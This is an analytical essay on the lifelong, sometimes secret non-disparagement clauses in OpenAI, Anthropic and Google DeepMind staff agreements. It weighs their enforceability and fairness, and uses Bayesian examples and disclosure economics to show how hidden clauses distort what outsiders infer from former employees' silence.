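The trial in spring 2026 did not settle it either. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the exit agreements were at most a side issue to both. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded a former executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving OpenAI. The judge ruled that the posts were hearsay and had no bearing on whether Musk had sued in time, the only point for which his lawyers wanted them.

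Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, did testify. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she spoke about OpenAI's shift from research towards products and the closure of its safety teams, not about the exit agreements. The jury also heard recorded evidence from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She said the board had "real doubts" about trusting what he told it. The dismissal came six months before the exit agreements became public, so her evidence is relevant to Altman's general reputation for candour but not to this episode.

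According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth. "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Altman said. Most people would have to give the same answer, and it doesn't show what he knew in 2023. The jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the substance of Musk's claims or on the exit agreements.

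### Whether staff had a real choice

OpenAI can argue that these employees could look after themselves. They were highly educated, often wealthy on paper, and able to pay for a lawyer. The 60-day provision was in papers they signed when they joined. Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement and kept his units. The man who hired a lawyer got OpenAI to drop its first threat, though it then made another.

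A new employee could learn from the line that she would one day have to sign a general release, but not that the release would bar her from criticising OpenAI for life. Had she known, she might have asked for different terms or taken a job elsewhere. She had more bargaining power before joining than she ever would again, because OpenAI was trying to recruit her and she had not yet earned anything it could take away. According to The Decoder, some of the former staff behind the 2025 brief said they knew of recruits who had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted OpenAI's nonprofit structure. People who chose an employer for its principles would probably have wanted to know about this clause.

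Colleagues who had already left could not easily warn a departing employee, since the agreement required them to keep its terms secret. In an ordinary workplace, news of a harsh exit contract spreads quickly, and the next person to resign talks to a lawyer first.

Once Ruth saw the full text, she might have had seven days to read it, find a lawyer who understood an unusual kind of equity, and decide whether to sign. This probably met the legal minimum. California requires an employer offering a separation agreement to tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer, and to give her at least five business days to do so. Seven calendar days usually include five business days, which may be what OpenAI's representative meant by "by the book". But the state also requires the period to be reasonable, and five business days is only the minimum. Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least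 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims, even when much less money is at stake.

Vox asked four experts in employment law whether OpenAI's conduct was standard. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". In the HR Policy Association survey, about half of employers said that disparaging the company could trigger a forfeiture clause. A clause of that kind can appear in the award itself, where an employee can read it before she starts earning the equity, whereas OpenAI's staff found out what they had to promise after they had done the work.

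So people consented in the narrow sense that they read a contract and signed it. Their signatures were a poor guide to what they would have agreed to if they had seen the terms at the start. Staff who resigned in 2024 with units worth a few months' salary had a real but unpleasant choice. To refuse, someone in Kokotajlo's position had to be willing to lose most of what the family owned, which few people are.

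### Whether the agreement was enforceable

Many people who read the first Vox report doubted that such a contract could be legal. The main argument against it is that an employer usually cannot buy a new promise with something it already owes. If Ruth's units were hers once they vested, OpenAI gave her nothing in exchange for her silence by letting her keep them, so her promise did not bind her.

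OpenAI's best answer is that she never fully owned the units. Her hiring documents made them conditional on a general release, so by signing one she met the last condition on her pay. Whether this argument works depends on what "a general release" meant.

If the term meant a plain waiver of legal claims, Ruth could have signed a one-page waiver, sent it to OpenAI and kept her units. OpenAI would have had no right to demand that she also promise not to criticise the company. If the term meant any document OpenAI chose to put under that heading, the company could have required her to hand over half her future earnings. Courts are reluctant to read a contract as letting one side fill in the terms later, and nobody would knowingly accept a job on that basis.

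OpenAI's best argument would be an intermediate reading, in which "a general release" could mean the kind employers normally use, which often includes a non-disparagement clause. But employers normally pay severance in exchange for such a release, and OpenAI would be claiming the usual terms without making that payment.

The argument is weaker for employees whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI also promised not to disparage them. Those employees did get something new, so a court would be less likely to find that OpenAI had given nothing in exchange. OpenAI left the mutual clauses in place when it withdrew the others.

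A signer could also have argued that the agreement was unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it. In California she would have had to show that both the way OpenAI obtained her signature and the terms themselves were unfair. The short deadlines and the surprise would have helped show the first, and a lifelong ban on criticism the second. California also forbids employers to make workers sign a release to collect wages they are already owed. It is uncertain whether a PPU counts as wages, since it was a claim on profits that might never arrive.

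The law governing the holding company might have favored OpenAI instead. Many such companies are formed in Delaware, whose courts tend to hold investors and partners to what they signed. In January 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold payments from former partners who had gone to work for competitors, because their partnership agreement allowed it. OpenAI could have argued that its staff had likewise accepted equity on the terms in the founding documents. But unlike OpenAI's staff, Cantor's partners could read in advance what would make them lose the money.

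OpenAI's second threat, to shut Ruth out of tender offers, was harder to challenge than its first. She had earned her units, but nobody had promised her a chance to sell them in a tender offer, and the founding documents left that to the company's discretion. An offer to let her sell was arguably something new, which would supply the exchange that the agreement otherwise lacked. She could reply that OpenAI had to use its discretion in good faith, and that excluding a former employee to keep her quiet was not good faith, but she could not count on that argument succeeding.

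No public ruling settles any of this, because OpenAI withdrew most of the clauses before anyone tested them. Even a legally weak contract could still pressure someone to sign. Suppose a lawyer had told Ruth that she had an 80% chance of keeping her $300,000 if she refused to sign and OpenAI fought her. Refusing would have carried an expected loss of $60,000, plus the lawyer's fees and perhaps years in which she could not sell, while signing would have cost her no money.

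## How Anthropic and Google DeepMind obtained similar promises

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got staff to promise never to criticise them, though neither is known to have threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Anthropic offered departing employees severance money in exchange for the promise. In Britain, Google DeepMind made the promise a condition of employment, so employees could make it before they had seen anything to criticise.

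### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's agreements became public in mid-2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic too had asked staff to promise not to criticise it and never to tell anyone about the promise, and had offered them significant money to agree. Outsiders could not easily check his claim, because the people who could confirm it had promised to keep the agreements secret.

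Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never made vested equity depend on such promises. But he confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He accepted that this conflicted with the company's mission, and said that it had been removing the terms since 1 June. This began two weeks after Vox's first report on OpenAI, but Anthropic told the public only after Habryka raised the matter.

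McCandlish was less convincing about the secrecy. He said that signers were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka answered that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade any mention of the promise. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that his own agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. He thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then said it was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, an indirect admission that it had.

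Nanda published the main clauses after Anthropic released him from them. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and Anthropic's directors, officers and employees had the same protection. Because the clause lists disparaging and untrue remarks separately, a true but disparaging remark could break it. Both sides also had to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, a requirement close to J.P. Morgan's wording and stricter than OpenAI's.

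The same clause covered the circumstances that led to the end of Nanda's work at Anthropic. For someone who leaves over a disagreement, this could matter more than the ban on criticism. If Ruth had left because she thought the company was rushing its tests, and then signed this agreement, she could not have given that reason, however politely. Nanda's agreement made some exceptions, including one for his farewell letter to colleagues and two more that he had asked for and preferred not to describe.

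The agreement also left him free to make protected disclosures under British whistleblowing law, to report crimes to the police and regulatory breaches to a regulator, and to take part in investigations. He could contact the authorities first, which J.P. Morgan's clients could not do. But Britain had no dedicated AI regulator in 2022, so it would have been hard to find a regulator to take a concern about a model that broke no existing rule.

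In return, Nanda received a cash payment, whose size he did not disclose. He had no equity for Anthropic to threaten, and he described nothing improper in the company's treatment of him. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement and negotiated some changes, though Nanda did not contest the promise of silence. He thought paying for the lawyer was unusually generous, but it may have been less unusual than he supposed, because British employees generally need independent advice before they can validly sign away their statutory claims, and employers often pay for it. Still, Anthropic's treatment of him compares well with OpenAI's seven-day deadlines and warnings about equity.

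Once he was free to speak, Nanda had little criticism of Anthropic. He broadly admired the company and would have considered going back. His main objection was that it seemed too willing to advance what AI can do and so worsen the race between developers. He also disliked concealed non-disparagement agreements in general. Anthropic had paid to keep these views private for about two years, with no obvious benefit to itself.

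Nobody has published a count of the people who signed. Another former employee, who left in mid-2023, said that Anthropic had not offered him such an agreement, so not everyone who left received the default terms. McCandlish did not say how many people did, or whether Anthropic ever offered severance to people who resigned.

Quite possibly, nobody at Anthropic gave the clauses much thought. One start-up founder wrote that they had received two severance templates, one from a large investor's personnel team and one from a leading law firm, and that both included promises not to disparage the company and to keep the agreement confidential. The law firm's version covered the "terms and contents" of the agreement but not its existence. British settlement agreements often cover both the contents and the existence, so a lawyer may have supplied Anthropic's stricter wording as a matter of routine.

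That would make the clause a careless mistake rather than a plan to silence people. Anthropic would deserve more blame if its leaders had asked for the secrecy, or had insisted on it when a signer objected. Nanda's account doesn't settle either question, because he never asked Anthropic to remove the clause. But a company that tells the public it is unusually careful should probably review the terms of its severance agreements.

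### Google DeepMind's employment terms

The Google DeepMind clause became public because two researchers objected to the company's military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one of them, Sofia Liguori, joined the London laboratory in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. She came to oppose Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the US military. The day after Google announced a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped working, taking sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

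On 21 October she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life," but she criticised it under her own name anyway. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes her as saying that her colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and felt watched. Her remarks suggest that the contract was only part of what kept them quiet. Employees can have those fears without a non-disparagement clause, since a company can pass over a troublesome employee for promotion without citing a contract.

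Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had resigned earlier that month, also over military work. He posted the text of the clause on the day of Liguori's interview. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. He had complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, before he resigned, but he said nothing changed.

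Kirsch put more weight on the contract than Liguori did. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes him as saying that staff were scared to speak out about AI safety and warfare because their contracts forbade public criticism. Google replied that employees had dedicated channels for raising concerns safely, and that it had strict policies against retaliation. Those channels may work well for reporting misconduct, but they are less useful to someone like Liguori, who objected to a policy that Google's management had adopted deliberately.

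After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens of them joined a discussion on Google's internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post read one contract, interviewed two current employees who would not give their names, and reported the protest on 3 November. That contract applied after employment ended and had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

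One of the two employees told the newspaper that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about a technology that is changing so fast, and that people often learn of possible harms only when staff speak out. NDTV also reports an employee's view of Google's motive: "If it is not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Being unenforceable doesn't quite show that a clause was meant to intimidate, because companies often copy old clauses into new contracts, sometimes after the original reason for them is gone. But the clause can intimidate people whether or not Google intended it to, and both employees insisted on anonymity.

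Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and it dropped the post-employment part for new hires. The protesters also wanted it to change existing contracts.

It is unclear how many people the clause covers. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that many staff signed it as a condition of employment, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that no figure has been made public. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* goes further than the evidence by describing the ban as if it applied to DeepMind's staff in general and calling it an NDA. The known contracts belong to British staff, and they are protesting against a non-disparagement clause.

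The clause probably did not ban signatories from mentioning it. Kirsch complained that it lasted forever and had no exception for protected disclosures, and he would likely have complained about such a ban too. Liguori described the clause on the BBC, her colleagues discussed it openly at work, and none of the press reports mentions a duty to hide it. The full agreement is not public, however, so it could still contain a secrecy term.

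Even without secrecy, some of the staff seem not to have known what they had signed until Liguori's interview prompted them to check. A sentence in a new employee's paperwork is easy to miss or forget. But once one person had mentioned the clause, the others could compare contracts and complain together, and a Google executive answered them within nine days. Anthropic's signers could not do this because each had promised not to tell the others, and Nanda's agreement stayed hidden for about two years.

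### The three bargains compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people signed | On leaving | On leaving; some staff outside the US agreed in their employment contracts | For many, on taking the job |
| What they got in return | Equity they had already earned | Severance pay | The job |
| How long it lasted | For life | No end date in the clauses Nanda published | For life |
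| Whether it hid itself | Yes: its terms | Yes: its terms and existence, in Nanda's agreement | No sign of this |
| Carve-outs | Charges filed with US state and federal agencies, and information for their investigations | In Nanda's agreement, protected disclosures and reports to police and regulators | None for protected disclosures, according to Kirsch |
| Who was covered | Departing staff with vested equity | People offered severance, by default, and some staff outside the US | Some British staff; number unknown |

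Much of the Anthropic column is based on one agreement, written under British law, that listed Nanda as a consultant. Anthropic's American agreements may have had different carve-outs or narrower secrecy terms. The evidence that Anthropic used non-disparagement terms by default is stronger, because it comes from McCandlish.

xAI is missing from the table because the terms it quoted in its lawsuit concern confidential information and company files. They don't show whether it also asks staff not to criticise it.

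British law overrides a contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Kirsch could make his in September even though Google DeepMind's agreement had no carve-out. The omission matters less in court than it does to employees, who would not know about this protection if they had read only the contract. The carve-out in Nanda's agreement may have given him few new rights, but he could learn about the rights he had by reading it.

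Google DeepMind's clause also covers people whom a severance agreement would miss. Suppose Ruth resigns from Anthropic because she disagrees with its safety policy, and the company offers her no severance. Unless her employment contract already contained a non-disparagement term, she can criticize the company after she leaves. If it offers her $40,000 in severance, she can turn the money down and keep that freedom. At Google DeepMind, she would already have agreed to the clause when she joined. People who resign in protest often have the most to say in public and are the least likely to receive severance.

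OpenAI tied the promise to equity, but Google is not reported to have attached any money to it. Liguori and Kirsch still risked a lawsuit when they spoke, which is frightening, but Google would have had to bring the case and justify a lifelong ban on criticism to a British judge. A lawsuit would also have drawn far more attention to what they had said.

### Whether new money makes the bargain acceptable

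Anthropic's bargain was fairer to the signer than OpenAI's. Ruth loses nothing by refusing $40,000 that nobody owed her, whereas refusing OpenAI's agreement puts $300,000 of her own pay at risk. Paying new money also removes the main doubt about whether the contract is valid. On this view, a person can decline terms she dislikes, and if she accepts, she has sold something she had the right to sell.

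Declining is not always simple. A person who has just lost her job may need the severance to pay the rent, or may be unable to think about what she will want to say in two years. Even Nanda, who had a lawyer and no equity at stake, later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing. These are reasons to give people more time and better advice, but adults make worse bargains every day, and few people would want the law to stop Ruth from taking the money if she understood the terms.

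Google DeepMind can use the same defence, because a salary is also new money. The defence is stronger there in one respect, since a recruit could read the clause before accepting, while OpenAI's recruits saw only a reference to a general release. But Ruth would be promising silence before she had run any tests, when she couldn't yet know, as she would on leaving, what they found and roughly how much she minded. She would reasonably place little value on her right to criticise a company she is excited to join. The clause is also a small part of a large package, and hardly anyone turns down a job at a leading laboratory over one sentence in the paperwork.

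All of this concerns fairness between the company and the employee. The public loses information under these agreements, though it is not a party to them.

Suppose Ruth would give up her right to criticise the company for as little as $10,000, and the company would pay up to $60,000 to avoid her criticism. If they agree on $40,000, both benefit, and together they gain $50,000. But if customers, legislators and people deciding whether to work there would have gained $100,000 from hearing her views, the deal leaves everyone taken together $50,000 worse off. Nobody can measure the public's loss this precisely, but Ruth and the company have no reason to consider it, whatever its size.

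The problem gets worse if a company sets each person's offer separately, because it will pay most for the silence of whoever could embarrass it most. Anthropic's default terms were better in this respect, because a company that offers the same clause to everyone who gets severance isn't paying to hide a particular scandal. But it will sometimes hide one by accident, and it will also silence people like Nanda, whose mild criticism might have been useful to the company.

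A commentary in Fortune (2024) explains why outsiders need to hear from people who have left. Staff can come to accept a senior colleague's behaviour as normal at their workplace, while the public, without the company's biases, might see it quite differently. Its claim that these clauses eliminate all accountability goes too far, since courts, regulators and reporters can still find things out. But the basic point applies to AI safety as well as to bad managers, because a team that is used to skipping a test may need an outsider to notice that something is wrong.

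Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a similar case about AI companies. He wants staff to object loudly when their employer behaves badly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly, because events often move too fast to wait for legislation. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep good people. If he is right, criticism by former employees is one of the few quick ways to put pressure on an AI company, and the company can avoid it cheaply with a few months' severance.

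The public's loss is limited, because Ruth's test result would be confidential anyway and some of the opinions the clause suppresses will be wrong. Spider's Web points out that criticising her employer does not make an employee an impartial judge. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or disagree with a decision the company was entitled to make. That is a good reason to hear the company's reply as well. Readers can and often do discount what a bitter former employee says, but they have to hear it first.

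The objection on the public's behalf would also count against agreements that most people would allow, such as a bakery paying a dismissed manager to go quietly, or a harassment settlement in which the victim wants privacy as much as the employer does. A bakery's customers can taste the bread and an inspector can visit the kitchen, but outsiders have no such check on an unreleased AI model, and they depend much more on what the people who built it are willing to say. The case against buying silence is therefore stronger for an AI company than for most employers, and stronger still for one that asks the public to trust it on safety. McCandlish accepted something close to this when he said that the routine use of these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission.

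Payment is the weakest justification for hiding that the promise exists. A company can pay Ruth $40,000 for her silence, and keep the sum private, without also making her hide the promise. Making her hide it misleads the reporter, who has been paid nothing.

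## What outsiders can infer from silence

The reporter has noticed that none of Ruth's former colleagues has criticised the company either. If they are all free to speak, their silence reflects well on the company. If they have all promised not to criticise it, the reporter can learn nothing from their silence. Self-concealing clauses make it hard to tell which is the case, and someone who has never heard of them will probably assume that the former colleagues are free to speak.

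### How far a secret promise can mislead

Suppose the reporter starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company has a serious safety problem. Ten people who knew its work well have left. If there is a problem, each person who is free to speak up has a 30% chance of doing so. If there isn't, each still has a 2% chance of complaining in public, because some people leave angry and some are mistaken.

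All ten stay silent. If they are free, the probability of this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, when the company has a problem, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, when it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance of a problem as

(0.5 × 0.028) / (0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.817) ≈ 0.03.

The reporter has gone from 50% to about 3%, and is right to do so.

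If the reporter knows that all ten people have promised silence, they would have been silent either way, so their silence is not evidence and the chance stays at 50%. If the promises are secret, the reporter assumes the ten are free to speak and calculates a chance of 3%, which wrongly favours the company.

The secrecy also hurts anyone who does speak. Suppose nine of the ten signed and the tenth refused, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, and now says publicly that the company has a problem. A reporter who initially puts the chance of a problem at 50% and knows about the nine agreements can ignore the nine silences, so the criticism raises that estimate to 94%. If the reporter instead thinks all ten are free to speak, they will weigh one critic against nine people who apparently saw nothing wrong. The critic then looks like someone with a grudge, and the reporter's estimate falls to 42%.

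| What the reporter believes about the silent people | All ten silent | One critic, nine silent |
|---|---|---|
| They are free to speak | 3% | 42% |
| They have promised silence | 50% | 94% |

Under a self-concealing clause the reporter uses the top row when the bottom row is correct.

Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct only if the former employees decide independently of each other, given whether the company has a problem. But colleagues talk to each other and fear the same executives. If all ten always made the same choice, their silence would be no stronger evidence than one person's, and the chance of a problem would fall only from 50% to about 42%. Most groups are between these extremes, so ten silences are weaker evidence than multiplying would make them, and a secret clause misleads people somewhat less.

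The example also assumes that companies with and without problems are equally likely to ask for promises of silence. If 60% of troubled companies did so and only 40% of the others, learning that a company had asked for such a promise would raise the chance of a problem from 50% to 60%. The company would then have one more reason to hide the promise. But if companies mostly copy these promises from a law firm's template, as Anthropic may have done, they are weak evidence of a problem.

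A reporter who knows about self-concealing clauses can allow for them. If the reporter thinks there is a 10% chance that all ten people are under one, their silence lowers the estimated chance of a problem to 13% instead of 3%. If the reporter puts the chance of a clause at 50%, the estimate falls only to 36%. This is unfair to companies that never used such a clause, because they get less credit when former staff who are free to complain don't.

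### When silence gives people away

People who are not bound by such an agreement could clear up doubt about their silence by saying so. A well-known result in economics implies that, under the right conditions, all of them would, and outsiders could then infer that anyone who stayed silent was bound.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows how many. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects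 buyers to reason this way does best to state the true number, unless the box is empty, in which case silence works equally well.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that the same holds for a salesman with several pieces of data who can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer treats anything withheld as bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reveals everything. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with 100 apples has the most to gain from saying so. Once he does, the seller with 99 is the best of those who haven't spoken, so he speaks too, and so on down.

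Former employees who never promised not to criticise a company have the most reason to say so. Once they have all done so, people with mild restrictions have a reason to describe them, so that nobody mistakes them for people under a lifelong ban. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, who had left OpenAI without ever being under a non-disparagement agreement, volunteered that they did have an ordinary, time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company. If everyone behaved like this, only people under a self-concealing clause would stay silent, and outsiders could infer the clause from their silence.

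A clause that hides an agreement's existence works only because many people who are free to speak also stay quiet. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the two usual explanations for incomplete unravelling. One is that disclosure may have a downside, so people with only fairly good news keep it to themselves. The other is that the audience may not know whether the speaker has any information, so silence looks the same as ignorance. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling fails when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows.

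Ignorance is a good explanation for silence about a company's safety problems. Someone who left the billing department may not know of any, so a reporter should give that person's silence little weight. Ignorance is a poorer explanation for silence about what someone signed, since most people know what they signed, although some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had to check.

The drawbacks of speaking up explain more of that silence. A seller gets a better price by showing that a box is full, but most former employees gain nothing by letting people know they are free of an agreement. In the discussion of the canary proposal, Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of OpenAI's agreements, suggested why so few people had said that OpenAI had released them. He thought some still feared retaliation or wanted time to think, and most did not want to be associated with a controversy. Many, he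 said, had no wish to criticise their old employer, so the matter seemed unimportant to them.

Similar pressures keep people from criticising AI companies at all. Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had signed OpenAI's release. She thought the strongest pressures against criticism were ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and the companies' informal power, such as making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. If she is right, the 0.3 in the reporter's calculation may be much too high for many people, even when they are free to speak. If the figure were 0.1, silence from ten people who are free to speak would lower the chance of a problem only to about 30%.

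A reporter usually can't see what a particular person would lose by speaking. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a speaker who knows the cost of disclosure and an audience that has to guess it. In the model, people disclose more when the obstacles are smaller and when the audience is more uncertain about the underlying facts. Full disclosure can still occur when costs are positive, especially if extreme outcomes are fairly common. The model fits former employees only loosely, because it assumes speakers want to raise the audience's opinion of something, such as a share price. But it supports reading more into the silence of someone who has retired and sold their equity than into that of someone who still needs the company's cooperation.

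Audiences can also fail to be suspicious when they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. Someone reading about an AI company rarely gets such feedback, because the exit agreements seldom come to light.

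Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't check "I never signed anything" the way a buyer can count apples. The company could contradict a signer who said it falsely, but would have little reason to, since the lie helps hide the agreement. Still, a leaked document could disprove the statement, and most people would be reluctant to put their name to such a lie.

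Asking people directly makes it easier for them to answer. Shortly before Vox's first report, someone asked a person who had just left OpenAI to confirm or deny having signed an NDA, and the person replied, "No comment." Another reader concluded from several such replies that there was an NDA that forbade people to mention it, which was roughly right. Suppose that half of a company's former staff have signed and all of them decline to answer a direct question, while 80% of the others answer "no". Then there is an 83% chance that someone who declines to answer has signed.

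### The canary proposal

Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If such a demand arrives, the company takes the statement down, and readers can infer that it received one without the company saying so.

On 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI began writing to former staff, the LessWrong user aysja proposed in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that former staff who were not under the non-disparagement clause say so publicly. The proposal resembled a warrant canary but did not require anyone to have made a statement in advance. If Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them, people will notice that Alice hasn't said the same.

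The proposal came with an incomplete list of former OpenAI employees. More than 500 people might have signed, but only five of them had publicly reported a waiver. According to a footnote, seven people had publicly said they were not subject to the terms. Anyone on the list could comment or email to have their entry updated.

How much outsiders can learn from silence depends on how many of the former employees who are free to speak do so. In a group of 100 former employees, for example, 50 might still be under the clause and unable to say so.

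| Share of free people who declare it | Free people who declare | Free people who stay silent | Bound people, all silent | Chance that a silent person is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 30% | 15 | 35 | 50 | 59% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 91% |

A campaign that reaches 30% of the people who are free to speak moves the estimate by only nine percentage points. Most of the benefit comes when nearly all of them have spoken.

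OpenAI's former staff were far from that point. At most a dozen of more than 500 had declared themselves free to speak, which could mean that most were still bound or that most of those who were free hadn't bothered to say so. Aysja suspected that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Piper, the Vox reporter, replied that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the waivers had all later told her they received one, as had many others. The overwhelming majority of those who got the email made no immediate public comment, and at least one person thought the secrecy clause still prohibited it.

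Piper had the better evidence because she had heard from people who had said nothing in public. Her sources were willing to talk to a reporter, so they were not a random sample, but if OpenAI had left out a large group, someone would probably have told her. The small number of canaries was mostly a sign that few people who are free to publish one do so.

Even a few canaries can help outsiders estimate whether the company has a problem. Suppose three of Ruth's ten former colleagues declare that they are free to speak and have no complaints. The reporter can count those three silences, ignore the other seven, and lower the estimated chance of a problem from 50% to 27%. That is higher than 3%, but it doesn't require guessing what the other seven signed. People who publish canaries may also be more outspoken than average, in which case the chance of a problem is slightly below 27%.

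### Objections to canaries

A company might write a contract that requires signers to deny having signed, which would make canaries much less useful. Suppose that 90% of the free people in the table say they are free, and ten of the 50 bound people falsely say the same. Then 18% of the people who say they are free are actually bound. OpenAI's existing agreement did not require such a denial.

One commenter warned that companies could write future agreements to block canaries. A company might ask every recruit to promise never to reveal whether they had signed anything on leaving. Even someone who later refused the exit agreement would then break a contract by publishing a canary. But the company would have to show the clause to every recruit, including those who turned down the job and were free to talk about it.

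Canaries can also be unfair to people who don't publish one. Aysja originally named nine former staff in senior positions as examples of people who might be bound, and later removed four of them. Three of the four, Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the British government's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, reported that they had never signed the agreement. The fourth, Barnes, reported that OpenAI had recently released her.

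Outsiders could not tell which of the nine were free. Garrett Baker opened a play-money prediction market on the question, and at one point its traders gave Zwetsloot a 60% chance, the same as three other people whose position was unknown. Irving had openly criticised OpenAI during the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and one commenter took this as good evidence that he was free. Another replied that Irving might have been saying only as much as he thought he could get away with.

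A more successful campaign is harder on the free people who ignore it. When 30% of free people declare themselves, 35 of the 85 silent people are free, and a sensible observer will not assume much about any of them. When 90% do, only five of the 55 silent people are free, and the observer will be 91% sure that each of those five is bound. Those five may never have seen the request, or may dislike answering to strangers on a forum. It would have been better for aysja to write to the nine people before naming them, though they held jobs in which the public had a fair interest, and the post said only that they might be bound.

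Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had suggested a different approach in 2018, which Barnes mentioned with approval. A company would let employees anonymously correct certain public statements and would have to display the corrections beside them. Barnes thought this would suit a promise to pause development at a certain level of capability until particular safeguards were ready. Because employees would risk less by speaking anonymously, the absence of corrections would be better evidence that a statement was true. The scheme would also tell outsiders about the company without casting suspicion on any particular employee. But the company would have to agree to it, and employees would have to believe that the company could not identify them.

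### Former staff who judge AI companies

Aysja was most worried about people who now worked in government or tested AI models, including senior staff at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. Aysja argued that the public could hardly trust people to evaluate or regulate AI while they were legally barred from criticising a leading AI company. If they were also forbidden to mention that restriction, they had a conflict of interest that nobody could take into account.

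Hilton, who disclosed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, thought this was exaggerated. People in these jobs already avoid disparaging companies in public so they don't seem partisan, and several of the jobs require them to give up their equity. He would have been surprised if many of them had felt constrained in their official duties, though he agreed that this would be quite concerning. Some might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

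Hilton also thought aysja had misread the contract. The post described it as forbidding any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, based partly on a promise not to "interfere with" its relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. Hilton took this as a ban on stealing business relationships, and aysja added a note on 1 June acknowledging that he might be right. His reading is more natural, since the clause lists relationships and doesn't mention the company's value. The non-disparagement clause covers statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and a fair test report isn't written that way. An evaluator might still worry about being the first author of a report that rated OpenAI's model worse than its competitors'.

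Hilton's point about professional restraint applies only to public statements. Ruth might work at a safety institute for years without publicly criticising anyone, but she would still have to decide which tests to run and how firmly to word a warning to a minister. The clause covered statements to any third party, including ministers.

Even a modest effect on an evaluator's judgement would matter to people who rely on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the flaw existed, an evaluator who was free to criticise the developer would report it 80% of the time, and one who had promised not to criticise the developer would report it 60% of the time. Neither would report a flaw that wasn't there. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is 17% if the evaluator was free to criticise and 29% if she had made the promise. A reader who doesn't know about the promise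 will think it is 17% in both cases.

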